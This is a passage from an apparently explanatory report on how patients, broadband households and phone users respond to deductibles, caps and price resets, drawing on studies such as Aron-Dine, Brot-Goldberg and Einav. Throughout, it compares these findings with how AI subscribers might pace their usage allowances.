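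At one company, joining a month later reduced the chance of making a claim in the first three months by 1 percentage point, and spending in those months by 8 percent, relative to the plan without a deductible. At another, the reductions were 0.4 points and 2 percent. The sample from the third, the aluminum producer Alcoa, was too small to show a clear effect. Across all three companies, raising the future price by 10 cents reduced the chance of an early claim by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of about 58 percent, and reduced early spending by 7.8 percent. The elasticity with respect to the future price was −0.16 for making a claim and −0.56 for spending.

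The difference between early and late joiners disappeared in the same months of the following year, when everyone who had stayed had a full year of coverage. This makes it unlikely that late joiners were just healthier. Some employees passed the deductible within three months, so part of their early spending was on care that was already free, but a two-month window gave almost the same estimate. Aron-Dine and colleagues found the response in care outside hospital but could not detect one in hospital stays, which patients have less freedom to put off.

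They repeated the test with Medicare drug plans. People can enroll in the month they turn 65, but the plans reset every January, so a person's birthday determines how long the first period lasts. In plans with a deductible, a later birthday again means a higher future price. In plans without one, it tends to mean a lower future price, because there is less time to reach the higher prices of the doughnut hole. Among about 138,000 people, comparing the two kinds of plan gave an elasticity of about −0.25 for making an early claim. Because this estimate combines both kinds of plan, it does not show how strongly people held back when the price was going to rise.

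These results rule out complete myopia, but Aron-Dine and colleagues think patients plausibly respond to both today's price and the price they expect later. In their 2012 working paper, they used a simple model and data from the RAND experiment to compare the measured response with what full foresight would produce. They concluded that the measured response may be substantially weaker, though still strong enough to affect a year's medical spending.

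### A company that ended free care

*What Does a Deductible Do?* (Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues, 2017) studied a large American company that stopped offering free health care. Employees had to move to a plan with a family deductible of $3,000 to $4,000, after which they paid 10 percent of their bills up to a yearly maximum of $6,000 to $7,000. The company also paid roughly the amount of the deductible into each employee's health savings account. The main sample covered 22,719 employees and their families, 76,759 people in all, over six years.

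The switch reduced total medical spending by 11.8 to 13.8 percent. A year-by-year comparison in the same paper gives a first-year reduction of 11.1 to 15.1 percent. Employees had brought some care forward into the last free months, and the range depends on how much of that care they would otherwise have used in the new year. In the second year, spending was still 12.5 percent lower than before the switch.

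Much of the reduction came from people whose medical history made high spending predictable, and whose future price was therefore close to zero.

To find out when in the year people cut back, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared families with others who were in a similar position two years earlier, when care was free. They matched people by health, age and how their spending so far that year ranked against other people's. Without matching, the comparison would be misleading because families still under the deductible in August are usually healthier than those who have passed it.

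Families that had passed the deductible spent about as much as similar families had under free care. Those still under it spent 25 to 30 percent less per month on average. Months that began under the deductible made up 63 percent of all months but accounted for 91 percent of the first year's savings. In March, the sickest quarter of families still under the deductible spent about 25 percent less than their counterparts, even though they went on to spend about $15,000 on average over the rest of the year. Even the sickest tenth cut back early in the year, although their future price averaged 6 cents.

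Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also ran a regression that separates the effects of the spot price, the future price and the price each family had faced at the end of the previous year. With the last two held constant, being under the deductible reduced monthly spending by 42.2 percent. This is compatible with a 12 to 14 percent fall for the whole company, because the company's total includes the large bills of families that had already passed the deductible. The estimate is also larger than the 25 to 30 percent fall in average monthly spending, probably because the regression uses the logarithm of spending, which gives a lot of weight to months when a family goes from spending a little to spending nothing.

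The future price had much less effect. Families with a future price between about 28 and 73 cents spent only 6.7 percent less than those whose future price was zero, and by this measure, families with the highest future prices did not cut back.

People did not respond more to the future price after a year on the plan. But families that had ended the first year under the deductible reduced their monthly spending by about 10 percent in the second. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggest that people were learning from the price they had faced at the end of the previous year instead of working out the price to come. An AI subscriber who did the same would cut back this week because last week ended in a lockout, even if this week's workload was light.

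### Evidence from drug plans and the Netherlands

Some studies express foresight as a discount factor, the weight a person today gives to a dollar one period later. The factor ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the future to 1 for someone who counts it in full. *The Response to Dynamic Incentives in Insurance Contracts with a Deductible* (Klein, Salm and Upadhyay, 2020) compares widely varying estimates from Medicare drug plans. Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf found a factor of about 0.96 per week, or 0.12 over a year. Dalton, Gowrisankaran and Town found a factor of zero, which means that patients bought drugs as if the higher price in the coverage gap were not coming. Abaluck and colleagues also found substantial myopia.

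According to Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, all three groups found that people bought markedly less after entering the hole, even when they should have expected to end the year there. The groups disagree about what people do before they enter it. With a weekly discount factor of 0.96, a price increase three months away counts about 59 percent as much as an immediate one, and an increase next week counts almost as much. Someone who discounted at that rate would plan a weekly AI allowance nearly as well as a fully forward-looking user.

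Klein and colleagues studied the Netherlands, where every adult's health insurance has a deductible. The government raised the minimum deductible from €150 in 2008 to €375 in 2015. The researchers compared spending just before and just after the new year, leaving out the Christmas period, for people who had passed their deductible between February and August. Care was free for these people in December and full price in January, and this jump in the spot price was the same every year. Their future price in January rose with the deductible, from about 15 cents in 2009 to 22 cents in 2015. Spending dropped more in January when the future price was higher, whereas it should have dropped by about the same amount each year if only the spot price mattered.

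Raising the deductible by €100 reduced daily spending at the start of the year by about 3 percent. Klein and colleagues calculate that it would reduce spending over a full year by about €211 per person, or 10.55 percent, with about €120 of this coming from people looking ahead. This split is less certain than the January result because it relies on earlier research for the response to the spot price. The method also assumes that medical needs change in the same way around every new year. Patients who rush treatment into December could make the January drop look larger, but Klein and colleagues present evidence against this explanation.

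Their model also describes a patient who responds to both prices at once:

use = use when care is free − *ω* × [(1 − *β*) × spot price + *β* × future price].

Here *ω* is the extra care a patient uses when it is free instead of full price, and *β* runs from 0 for a myopic patient to 1 for one who looks fully ahead. Suppose *ω* is €2 a day, and in January the spot price is 1 and the future price is 0.2. Compared with when care is free, a myopic patient uses €2 less a day, a patient with a *β* of 0.5 uses €1.20 less, and a fully forward-looking patient uses €0.40 less. One study could correctly find that the patient with a *β* of 0.5 responds to the future price, and another could correctly find that the spot price matters more to that patient.

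### Why the findings differ

Park (2026), in *The Generosity Paradox*, still calls it an open question whether patients consider future prices. Park's evidence that they do includes Aron-Dine and colleagues, the Dutch study and a Swedish study by Johansson and colleagues (2023). Park also cites Brot-Goldberg and colleagues and a study of childbirth by Guo and Zhang (2019) as evidence that they don't.

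The answer affects whether charging patients more saves money. Suppose a household pays 20 percent of its bills up to a yearly maximum of $2,000. Without a deductible, it reaches the maximum after $10,000 of care. With a $1,000 deductible, it reaches the maximum after only $6,000, because it pays more of its early bills. A forward-looking household that would have used $7,000 of care may now use more, since care beyond $6,000 is free. Park calculates that adding a deductible could therefore raise total spending under many realistic plans, but the effect mostly disappears if patients are myopic.

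Another study, summarized in Elevance Health's *What Do Health Insurance Deductibles Do to Health Care Spending Growth?* (2026), found that high-deductible plans may reduce spending at first but do not slow its growth in the long run. Becker's reported in *HDHPs don't slow long-term healthcare spending growth* that where an employer had eliminated the low-deductible option, spending fell in the first year and then grew at about the same rate as in a control group. The initial fall resembles the one at the company that ended free care, but we cannot tell from yearly totals whether people were responding to the spot price or the future price.

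The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Aron-Dine and colleagues tested whether the future price has any effect, while Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared its effect with that of the spot price. But the sizes of the effects also differ. Late joiners faced a future price about 30 cents higher than early joiners did, which Aron-Dine and colleagues estimate would reduce early spending by roughly a fifth. At the company that ended free care, a similar or larger difference in the future price reduced spending by only about 7 percent.

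The size of the deductible may help explain this. The joining-date study and the Dutch study, which found more foresight, involved deductibles of a few hundred dollars or euros, which a patient could meet with a few visits or a single scan. At the company that ended free care, families had a deductible of at least $3,000, and Medicare patients reached the doughnut hole only after about $2,500 of drug spending. People may find it easier to account for a price change that is only a few purchases away. If so, AI subscribers might plan better for a five-hour limit than for a monthly one. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their methods and in the people they cover.

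Age is a less convincing explanation. Klein and colleagues found no sign of foresight in people under 45, and most employees at the company that ended free care were between 30 and 54. Yet the employees in the joining-date study were in their late thirties on average and still responded to the future price.

The kind of care could also matter, since people can put off a routine visit more easily than an emergency operation. But at the company that ended free care, people cut back on almost everything, including scans, preventive care and drugs for chronic conditions. Some of the strongest evidence of myopia comes from the doughnut-hole studies, even though people who take the same drugs every month should find their yearly costs fairly easy to predict.

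Expectant parents also know months ahead that the birth is likely to take them past the deductible. Guo and Zhang still found spending patterns consistent with myopia, according to Klein and colleagues. A shortage of cash cannot explain the behavior of the employees who lost free care, because most earned more than $100,000 a year and had money for the deductible in their health savings accounts.

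Patients may also notice the spot price more in some settings than in others. They see it on the bill, but have to work out the future price from the plan's rules and a forecast of the year's medical needs. At the company that ended free care, any charge was new and therefore easy to notice. Dutch patients pay the deductible to their insurer after treatment, not to the doctor or hospital, so they may be less aware of the spot price when they decide whether to seek care.

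Many patients don't know how much of their deductible is left, because insurers take time to process claims. Hoagland, Anderson and Zhu (2022), in *Medical Bill Shock and Imperfect Moral Hazard*, used differences in processing times to study how spending changes when the bill arrives. They found that household spending rose by 22 percent after a scheduled treatment, then fell by 11 percent once the bill came. One interpretation is that households had expected the treatment to use up more of the deductible than it did. An AI subscriber can check a usage meter without waiting for a bill, but still has to guess how much usage they will need for the rest of the week.

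## How patients move care across the date when prices reset

Patients who can't work out a future price in March may still notice in November that their care has become free and will stop being free on 1 January. Suppose a woman with a $1,500 deductible reached her out-of-pocket maximum in November. She has a sore knee, and her doctor suggests a scan and some physiotherapy, which together cost $1,200. Her insurer pays for all of it if she goes in December, but she pays the full $1,200 if she waits until January, because her deductible resets.

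How much she saves by going early depends on how much other care she will need the following year. If she will need little, she saves the full $1,200. If other treatment will take her past the deductible but not as far as the maximum, and she pays 20 percent of bills in that range, she saves only $240. If she is due for major surgery in the spring, she will reach the maximum anyway and saves nothing. She therefore has most to gain when she expects a healthy year. An AI subscriber with allowance left before a reset, by contrast, gains most from working early when the next week will be busy.

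Other patients can save money by waiting, such as a man who has spent almost nothing by November and knows he will have an operation in February. He should benefit from delaying his knee treatment until the new year. People with deductibles and out-of-pocket maximums gain by concentrating care in one year, whereas people with a usage allowance gain by spreading work over several periods. Because some patients hurry to get care in December while others delay it, total spending can look fairly steady even if many people are moving their care.

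### Separating shifted care from extra care

Lin and Sacks (2019), in *Intertemporal substitution in health care demand*, looked for this kind of movement in the RAND experiment. They compared families whose care was always free with families whose care became free once they reached their yearly maximum. If only today's price mattered, free care should have the same effect on both groups. They found a larger effect on families that had reached their maximum. They attribute the difference to these families stocking up on care because they knew they would soon have to pay again. A short-lasting price change had nearly twice the effect of a long-lasting one.

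Suppose a group of patients spends $400 a month at full price and $500 a month when care is always free, an increase of $100. If temporary free care has nearly twice that effect, they might spend $590 in December, which is $90 more than if care were going to stay free.

The $90 could be care that patients would otherwise have had in the new year, or care that they would never have had. We can tell which from spending in the months after the reset. In the table, nobody meets the new deductible before April, so $400 is the normal level of spending from January to March. Any shortfall is care that patients had already received in December.

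| What happened | December | January | February | March | Shifted | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the rise was timing | $590 | $340 | $375 | $395 | $90 | $0 |
| Part of it was timing | $590 | $380 | $390 | $400 | $30 | $60 |
| None of it was timing | $590 | $400 | $400 | $400 | $0 | $90 |

Spending can fall in January even if patients moved no care. In the bottom row, it drops by $190 only because care costs money again. If patients moved care forward into December, spending falls below its usual full-price level, then recovers as they come to needs they haven't already met. Some of December's care may also have been delayed from earlier in the autumn, while patients waited to reach the maximum, so the matching dip in spending can come before the December rise as well as after it.

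Mixing up the two kinds of care leads to bad forecasts. A researcher who saw spending jump from $400 to $590 might conclude that charging full price all year would save $190 a month, when the true figure is $100. According to Lin and Sacks, ignoring shifted care can overstate the savings from high-deductible plans by 20 percent or more. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it estimated how much people would use an unlimited plan from their usage on the last evening before a reset.

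### Dental plans with a yearly maximum

Dental insurance in the United States works more like an AI subscription than ordinary health insurance does, because the patient's price goes up with use. The plan pays some or all of each bill until its payments reach a yearly maximum, often around $1,500. After that, the patient pays everything until the plan year ends, and so has a reason to wait for the reset. Cleanings and other preventive care often don't count towards the maximum, much as Instant chat doesn't draw on the ChatGPT allowance.

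Cabral (2017), in *Claim Timing and Ex Post Adverse Selection*, estimated from dental claims that about 40 percent of people strategically delay treatment when they have an incentive to. An earlier version of the study, in Cabral's 2011 dissertation *Essays on insurance and taxation*, used claims from one large firm, so the share may differ among people with other jobs or plans.

*Maxed Out* (2026), a survey by the dental health charity CareQuest Institute, gives a similar figure for a slightly different measure. It reports that 12 percent of American adults with dental insurance said they had reached their maximum in the past year. Of these, 39 percent had stopped or delayed treatment until their benefits renewed, 39 percent had paid full price to continue, and 13 percent had negotiated a discount with their dentist. The survey offered "discontinued/delayed" as a single answer, so its results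 don't separate people who had a crown fitted in January from people who never went back. In claims records, both groups would produce a fall in the autumn, but only the first would produce a matching rise in January.

The survey also relies on memory. According to figures from dental plans, fewer than 5 percent of people reach the maximum, less than half the share that respondents reported. The differences by income are still informative. Among people who had reached the maximum, 59 percent of those with household incomes under $30,000 said it had kept them from seeking more treatment, versus 35 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Richer patients can more easily pay to avoid the wait, just as a company can buy AI credits when a student would wait for the reset.

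Waiting can save less than patients expect. ADA News, published by the American Dental Association, reports that many dentists see patients decline treatment or put it off until the maximum resets, but notes that plans often pay half the cost of a crown or less. A patient who waits until January for a $1,200 crown would therefore save at most $600. If the plan pays that $600, it also counts against the new year's maximum. If the patient would exhaust that maximum anyway, the insurer pays the same total over the two years and the patient saves nothing. Waiting saves money only if part of the next period's allowance would go unused, which is also true for an AI subscriber who would otherwise buy credits.

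Cabral argues that patients' ability to delay treatment explains why the market for dental insurance has largely unraveled. Of two people with equally bad teeth, the one who has put off several treatments has more reason to buy generous coverage. If enough people buy coverage only once they have a backlog, the insurer has to raise its price, and people without a backlog leave. Fixed enrollment periods make it harder to wait for a backlog before buying. AI plans generally let people upgrade whenever they like, so a subscriber could save up a month of work and then buy a large plan for one month. That would hurt a provider that set the large plan's price expecting most buyers to leave part of the allowance unused.

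### Spending accounts that expire

Dental patients usually delay care until after the reset, but an American flexible spending account gives people a reason to get care before it. An employee chooses how much untaxed pay to set aside for the year and can spend it only on approved costs, such as glasses, prescriptions and dental work. The whole year's amount is available from the first day, and the employee generally loses whatever remains at the deadline.

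Suppose an employee has $300 left in the account in the last week. The money has already come out of their pay and they can't get it back, so a $300 pair of glasses costs them nothing more. If they needed new glasses in the spring anyway, buying them now is pull-forward, and it leaves $300 of next year's account for something else. If they buy a spare pair only to avoid wasting the money, that is extra spending. Both purchases look the same on the day, but only the first replaces one the employee would have made in the spring.

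Spending should rise just before the deadline, which is not always 31 December. Some employers allow up to two and a half extra months, so a calendar-year account may expire on 15 March. Others let employees carry over a limited amount, so people with small balances have little reason to hurry. These differences help identify the cause of a rise, because in December deductibles are also about to reset and many people have time off. A March rise among employees with a March deadline would be much harder to explain by anything except the expiring balance. If their spending rose in December instead, the deadline would probably not be the cause.

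### Waiting for an announced price change

People can respond to the announcement of a one-time price change as well as to prices that reset every year. *The Anticipatory Effects of Medicare Part D on Drug Utilization* (Alpert, 2016) showed this for Medicare's drug coverage, which became law in December 2003 but began only in January 2006. For two years, older Americans knew that many of their drugs would soon be cheaper.

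Some older people might have put off a new drug until Medicare would help pay for it, while others might have started a long-term treatment sooner, knowing they could afford to continue it. Their drug use had been growing for years, but after the announcement it fell by about 6 percent. In 2006 it went back up to its long-run trend.

The fall came entirely from drugs for chronic conditions, such as cholesterol-lowering statins. Use of drugs for acute illnesses, such as antibiotics, didn't change after the announcement but rose once coverage began. People therefore cared about the price of both kinds of drug, but could put off only the drugs for chronic conditions. The fall was concentrated among people without drug insurance from an employer, people with below-median incomes and the youngest Medicare patients, who risked least by waiting. Alpert found no such fall among people aged 50 to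 58, who were too young for the program.

Alpert considered whether drug companies had raised prices early or insurers had cut coverage. Prices had not risen faster for the drugs that Medicare patients used most. Some types of drug insurance became slightly less common, but Alpert attributes this mainly to people's own choices about coverage. Neither higher prices nor reduced coverage would explain the difference between chronic and acute drugs.

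Accounting for the drop in drug use before coverage began cuts the program's estimated effect on use in its first year by about half. If use drops by 6 units while people wait and then rises by 12 when coverage begins, half of the rise just returns use to its old level. People don't necessarily catch up on the treatment they missed, since someone who delays a statin for a year does not take twice as many pills the next year. Much of the waiting probably meant less treatment overall, even though people waited to get a better price.

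The doughnut hole produced a similar delay every year. Alpert reports that Einav and colleagues found that patients in or near the hole at the end of the year put off buying some drugs until cheaper prices returned in January. Accounting for this delay reduced the predicted effect of closing the hole on drug use by two-thirds. If the same proportion applied to their earlier estimate of $180 a person, about $60 would be extra spending and the rest would be purchases people no longer postponed.

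Some studies have not found this kind of planning. Alpert cites Long and colleagues (1998), who saw no sign that people changed their use of care before gaining or losing insurance, and Gross (2009), who found that teenagers did not stock up on care before losing their family's coverage at 19. Most teenagers are healthy, so they may have had little to stock up on. The Medicare change was also unusually easy to notice, with wide publicity and two years' warning. AI users often get much less notice of a change in limits, but moving a task also takes much less time than arranging treatment.

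### How the length of the period matters

A deductible that resets twice a year gives patients another date to plan around. Hong and Mommaerts (2022), in *Time aggregation in health insurance deductibles*, compared a yearly deductible with a six-month one, setting the two so that the insurer would pay out the same amount on average. In their simplest example, a patient has a probability π of an expensive illness in each half of the year. The six-month deductible must then be

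(1 − π/2) × the yearly deductible.

If π is one half and the yearly deductible is $3,000, the six-month deductible is $2,250. A patient who falls ill in both halves of the year pays $4,500 under the six-month plan and $3,000 under the yearly one. But if the first treatment can wait until the second half, the patient pays the $2,250 deductible only once, whereas waiting saves nothing under the yearly plan.

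Hong and Mommaerts then built a fuller model using the 2013 insurance claims of more than 16 million people. If no one delayed care, a yearly deductible of $3,252 cost the insurer the same as a six-month deductible of $1,943. When patients could delay 40 percent of the care they needed in the first half of the year, the six-month deductible had to rise 22 percent, to about $2,379, to offset the cost of patients bunching their treatment. Patients who could neither borrow nor save sometimes chose not to delay, because they preferred two smaller bills to one large one.

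The length of the period hardly affected how much extra care people used. In a version of the model without delay, insurance led people to use $351 of extra care under the yearly deductible and $358 under the six-month one. In this model, a shorter period mainly changes when people get care.

The size of the shift is less certain. The 40 percent comes from Cabral's estimate for dental patients, and a smaller share of medical care can probably wait. The main version of the model assumes that waiting up to six months does patients no harm. It also ends on 31 December, so nobody in it can delay care into the next year, as real patients with a yearly deductible can. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much more shifting a six-month deductible would cause than a yearly one.

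AI users can put off more tasks until a five-hour reset than until a weekly or monthly one. But a five-hour allowance is small, so they should gain less by moving work across any one reset.

### Which care and which AI tasks can move

Patients can put off care when waiting does little harm. They can get it early when they know they will need it and the result will still be useful later. They can often do either with a dental crown, but neither with treatment for an infection. A statin is easy to put off but hard to bring forward, except by refilling a prescription a few weeks early.

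AI tasks differ in the same ways. Converting an old program to a newer language can usually happen this week or next, and the result will still be useful in a month. A summary of the week's sales can wait until after a reset, but nobody can write it before the sales are in. Fixing a website that has just gone down can't be moved earlier or later. Most of the short questions people ask in the middle of other work can't be moved either, because the answer is useful only at that moment.

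A large job is easier to move if the user can divide it. A dentist can fit one crown in December and another in January, so the patient draws on two years of benefits. A programmer can have an agent convert half of a program before the weekly reset and the rest after it. Patients also need an appointment, which may be hard to get in late December, while an AI subscriber can start a task minutes before the reset. The subscriber still has to write the instructions and check the results, so the easiest work to bring forward is a long job that an agent can do unattended and the subscriber can check the next day.

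## What people do as an allowance runs out

Of the allowances that economists have studied closely, capped home broadband is probably the most like an AI subscription. It is priced in almost the same way as a Copilot subscription, and households decide every day how much to use, whereas a patient may see a doctor only a few times a year.

### Broadband households near the allowance

Nevo and colleagues tested their model of a household's daily choices on hour-by-hour records from one internet provider. The records cover 54,801 subscribers over a billing cycle in May and June 2012, or about 1.64 million subscriber-days. About 42,500 of the subscribers had a data allowance, and the rest had kept older unlimited plans.

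Differences between heavy and light users can hide a slowdown. Suppose two households each have 100 GB a month, and one uses about 4 GB a day while the other uses 1 GB. After three weeks, the first has used 84 GB and the second 21 GB. A comparison of the two would suggest that people close to the cap use far more data than people far from it, even if the first household had started to cut back. Nevo and colleagues therefore compared each household with itself, using a regression of roughly this form:

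log(daily use) = household's usual level + effect of (share of allowance used, day of cycle) + trend + chance.

The first term removes the difference between heavy and light households. The second has a separate number for each combination of allowance used and time elapsed in the month. Because the regression uses logarithms, each number is a proportional change.

In the last days of the cycle, households that have used 80 to 100 percent of their allowance use about 34 percent less data than the baseline (an estimate of about −0.42), and those that have used less than 40 percent use about 8 percent more (about +0.08). A household that would otherwise use 1.5 GB a day, close to the average in the records, would use about 1.0 GB in the first case and 1.6 GB in the second.

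Neither household has paid anything extra at that point, so a myopic household would have no reason to change its use. The model predicts both changes for households that look ahead.

*Demand for residential broadband*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that households that finished very close to their allowance used about 20 percent less on the last day of the billing cycle than on the first day of the next. Those well below it used about 10 percent more on the last day, and those well above it hardly changed. A household might also come close to its allowance because guests stayed for two weeks, then use less once they left, but its use would not jump back up when the new cycle began. Billing cycles began on different dates for different households, so a holiday or a big football match is unlikely to explain the pattern.

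The jump after the reset could still include films that people had put off watching. Nevo, Turner and Williams (2016), in the *Supplement to “Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband”*, looked for this among households that finished the cycle at 80 to 120 percent of their allowance. They found no sign that these households used more than usual in the first few days of the new cycle, as they should have if they had been waiting for the reset. The households seem to have gone without the data, or perhaps used another connection that the provider couldn't see.

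The extra 10 percent on the last day is a small late rush, but it isn't evidence that people used data earlier than they otherwise would have. A household whose data is about to expire can watch one more episode and still watch just as much the following week.

The cap mattered more to some households than to others. The most common type in the model, more than 28 percent of subscribers, regularly watched online video and responded strongly to price. Another type mostly browsed the web and was very unlikely to reach the allowance. These households seem to have chosen their plan for its speed, as someone might buy a large AI plan for access to a better model.

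Nevo and colleagues also tested how fully households took the shadow price into account. In their model, each type of household could treat a dollar of shadow price as 50 cents, a dollar or $1.50 of actual overage charges. A household that counts the shadow price in full should have cut back before it reaches the allowance, so its use should not drop suddenly there. They estimated that 91.0 percent of subscribers counted the shadow price in full, 3.1 percent undercounted it and 5.9 percent overcounted it.

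That is much more foresight than most of the health studies found, but the test assumed that every household counted at least half of the shadow price. When the researchers separately assumed that nobody looked ahead, the model understated the response to price by an average of 38.6 percent because it treated the slowdown before the cap as chance.

Even so, the jump at the reset is hard to explain without some foresight. Households may plan better than patients because a billing cycle lasts only a month and they use data every day, so they know roughly how quickly they use it up.

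### What the last gigabytes were worth

The average household would have paid 36 cents a month for an extra gigabyte of allowance. If data had been free, the household would have used about 66 GB a month and got about $165 of value from it, an average of $2.50 per gigabyte. Nevo and colleagues conclude that the data people give up under a usage charge is worth much less to them than the data they keep.

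The 36-cent average is low partly because few households needed more allowance. The median household used only 24 GB a month, and a household that always has half its allowance left gains nothing from an extra gigabyte. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a household close to the cap would pay.

A better test is to simulate what people would do under different prices, as Nevo and colleagues did. In their simulations, charging for heavy use reduced traffic without making subscribers much worse off than in a market with only unlimited plans. Most of the lost traffic had little value to them. The charges also moved money from subscribers to the provider, by an amount that depended on the assumed price of an unlimited plan. To check the model, the researchers used it to predict traffic growth at another provider that had no usage charges. The prediction was close to the actual growth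 of about 102 percent between June 2012 and June 2015.

The reduction in traffic may come mainly from a small group of heavy users. *Usage-Based Pricing of Residential Broadband* (Malone, Turner and Williams) studied more than 75,000 subscribers and found that usage-based pricing reduced use and slowed its growth among the heaviest users.

These results suggest that a price can lead people to drop their least valuable use first. A hard cap is less selective. Someone who has run out of data on a plan with overage charges can skip a film and still pay for a work call, but under a hard cap they lose both.

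### Drug buyers at the coverage gap

Einav and Finkelstein explain that making insurance more generous as bills grow is a natural way to discourage unnecessary care while protecting people against the largest costs. Medicare's doughnut hole instead made coverage less generous for part of the year, because lawmakers wanted to cover the sickest patients but also limit the program's cost. The average patient who entered the hole paid about 60 cents more for each dollar of drugs.

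Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf (2015), in *The Response of Drug Expenditure to Nonlinear Contract Design*, studied the purchases of about 1.7 million older Americans between 2007 and 2009. About a quarter reached the hole in a given year. To measure the cluster of people whose spending stopped near the start of the hole, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of people at lower spending levels and extended it past that point. They found 29 percent more people within $200 of that point than the curve predicted.

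The government raised the start of the hole from $2,400 in 2007 to $2,510 in 2008 and $2,700 in 2009, and the cluster moved with it. People had no other obvious reason to stop at those amounts.

Among people who joined when the program began in January 2006, the excess in the cluster grew from 9 percent in the first year to 29 percent by 2009. Patients may have learned about the hole, or pharmacists may have started warning them. AI subscribers have less time to learn a particular set of limits, because providers have changed theirs several times in a year, but a weekly cap gives them many more chances to practice than a yearly one.

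People don't cluster at every price increase. Einav and colleagues cite Ito (2014), who found no clustering where the price of household electricity steps up. They suggest that patients respond more because the pharmacy tells them the current price each time they buy. An AI subscriber with a meter can see how much allowance is left, but the price of the next request stays at zero until the allowance is gone.

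Patients did not behave as theory predicts at the deductible either, since Einav and colleagues found no shortage of people who stopped there.

The timing of purchases shows that people slowed down. Of those who finished the year within $200 of the start of the hole, 84.6 percent filled at least one prescription in December. Einav and colleagues estimate, based on people who spent less, that 92.3 percent would have done so without the price increase. The drop was smaller in earlier months but already visible in September. It appeared even among people who were not yet close to the hole in September but ended the year near it, so at least some were responding to a price they had not yet had to pay.

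A patient who knew in January that they would end the year in the coverage gap would have had no reason to wait until autumn to cut back. The late slowdown makes more sense if patients only gradually learned how much medicine they would need. An AI user with an unpredictable week would probably also slow down most toward the end of the week, once it became clear that the allowance might not last.

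People cut back most on expensive drugs. The chance of buying a branded drug in December fell by 20 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for a generic. The patient's share of the price rose by a similar amount for both, but a branded prescription cost about $130 on average and a generic about $20, so entering the hole added about $78 to what the patient paid for the branded drug and $11 for the generic. AI subscribers who are running low on their allowance have a similar reason to give up the model that uses it up fastest before they give up the others.

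Unlike the broadband households, many patients caught up after the reset. Einav and colleagues divided each person's January spending by their monthly average from March to June. This ratio was 33 percent higher for people who had finished the previous year just inside the hole than for those who had finished well short of it. The difference was 38 percent among people whose plans had no deductible in either year, and 19 percent among those who had to meet a new deductible in January and so saved less by waiting.

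Postponement explains only part of the slowdown, because some people gave up the drugs altogether. When the researchers added the extra January purchases back to the previous year's total, people still clustered near the start of the hole.

The published estimates of the effect of closing the hole are smaller than those in the 2013 working paper. Annual drug spending would rise by about $150 a person instead of $180, and about a quarter of the increase, rather than almost half, would come from people who would otherwise have stopped short of the hole. After accounting for postponed purchases, the net increase could be as little as $45.

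Drugs and online video probably differ here because a patient who skips a refill in December still needs the drug in January, while a household that misses an evening of television has something new to watch the next day.

### Which drugs patients gave up

Broadband households seem to have dropped data they didn't value much. In *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2021) tested whether patients were as selective about their medicines. As in the joining-date study, they compared people who had joined in different months. In 2008, someone who joined in February had $2,510 of drug spending before the hole began, or $228 a month for the eleven months left in the year. Someone who joined in September had the same amount for four months, or $628 a month.

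The researchers focused on people who spent enough in their first 90 days to be at risk of reaching the hole, but not enough to pass through it to the generous coverage beyond. For each month earlier that they had joined, these people were 5.2 percentage points more likely to be in the hole by December and took 3.65 fewer drug-days of medicine (a drug-day is a day's supply of one drug).

Some of these people died as a result. Chandra and colleagues estimate that having $100 less to spend each month before the hole raised the monthly death rate by 16.4 deaths per 100,000 people, or 13.9 percent. The increase appeared in December, when patients were waiting for prices to reset, and disappeared after the government began to close the hole in 2011. The researchers also ran 541 comparisons in groups whose joining month did not affect their drug prices, and only 14 produced an effect as large.

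Among people at high risk of a heart attack or stroke, a $100 smaller monthly budget led to 2.46 fewer drug-days of heart medicines such as statins and blood pressure drugs, compared with 0.60 fewer among lower-risk patients. People in richer areas cut back about as much as those in poorer ones, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the full explanation. Stopping some of these drugs suddenly can be worse than never having taken them, but many patients may not have known the danger. In a survey of people of Medicare age who were taking medication, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

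Patients also tended to stop all their drugs at once. In an earlier version of the study, Chandra and colleagues reported that price increases led 18 percent more patients to fill no prescriptions at all, regardless of how many drugs they had been taking. A patient on six drugs who responds this way stops taking even the most important one.

A cap can therefore reduce use without cutting the least valuable use first. An AI subscriber who sees that 90 percent of the week's allowance is gone may stop using the assistant altogether, even for the one important task on Friday. This is less likely with AI than with heart medicine, because users usually know within minutes whether an answer was useful, while a patient can't feel a statin working.

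Patients' share of costs in the doughnut hole fell in stages from 2011 until 2020, when it reached the 25 percent they paid just before entering it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 then abolished the doughnut hole from 2025 and capped patients' own payments at $2,000 that year. Under the standard plan, the patient's share now only falls as spending grows, so researchers can't use recent Medicare records to study how people respond to a rising price.

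### Phone users who misjudged their calls

To pace their use carefully, people need to know how much they have used and guess how much more they will need. Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, found that mobile phone customers had trouble with both. They studied the bills of students at an American university in the early 2000s, when a monthly fee typically bought a fixed number of minutes and each extra minute was expensive.

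Students who had made many calls early in the month generally didn't cut back later to avoid the charge, which suggests that they weren't keeping track of their minutes. They also underestimated how much they would call on average and how much that would vary from month to month. Grubb and Osborne estimate that these mistaken forecasts cost the average customer $42 a year.

Suppose a student expects to use about 300 minutes every month and chooses a plan with 350. If the student uses 250 minutes one month and 450 the next, the average matches the plan's 350. But the 100 minutes left over from the first month have expired, so the student pays $40 for 100 extra minutes in the second, at 40 cents a minute.

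American phone companies later agreed to alert customers who reached their allowance. Grubb and Osborne predicted that this would leave the average customer $33 a year worse off, because companies would raise monthly fees to make up for lost overage charges. They also found that the alerts would have had little effect if customers had predicted their use accurately.

A usage meter should make it easier for AI subscribers to track their use than it was for these students, but forecasting it may be harder. A phone call uses one minute of allowance per minute, while the number of tokens a coding agent uses depends on what it finds in the code. A subscriber who underestimates that number can run out early in the week without being myopic or impatient.

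### Food benefits that run low

Other people know how much they have and still use it too quickly. In *Is There a Daily Discount Rate?*, Shapiro (2005) found that American families on food stamps, a monthly government benefit for buying groceries, ate 10 to 15 percent fewer calories at the end of the benefit month than at the start.

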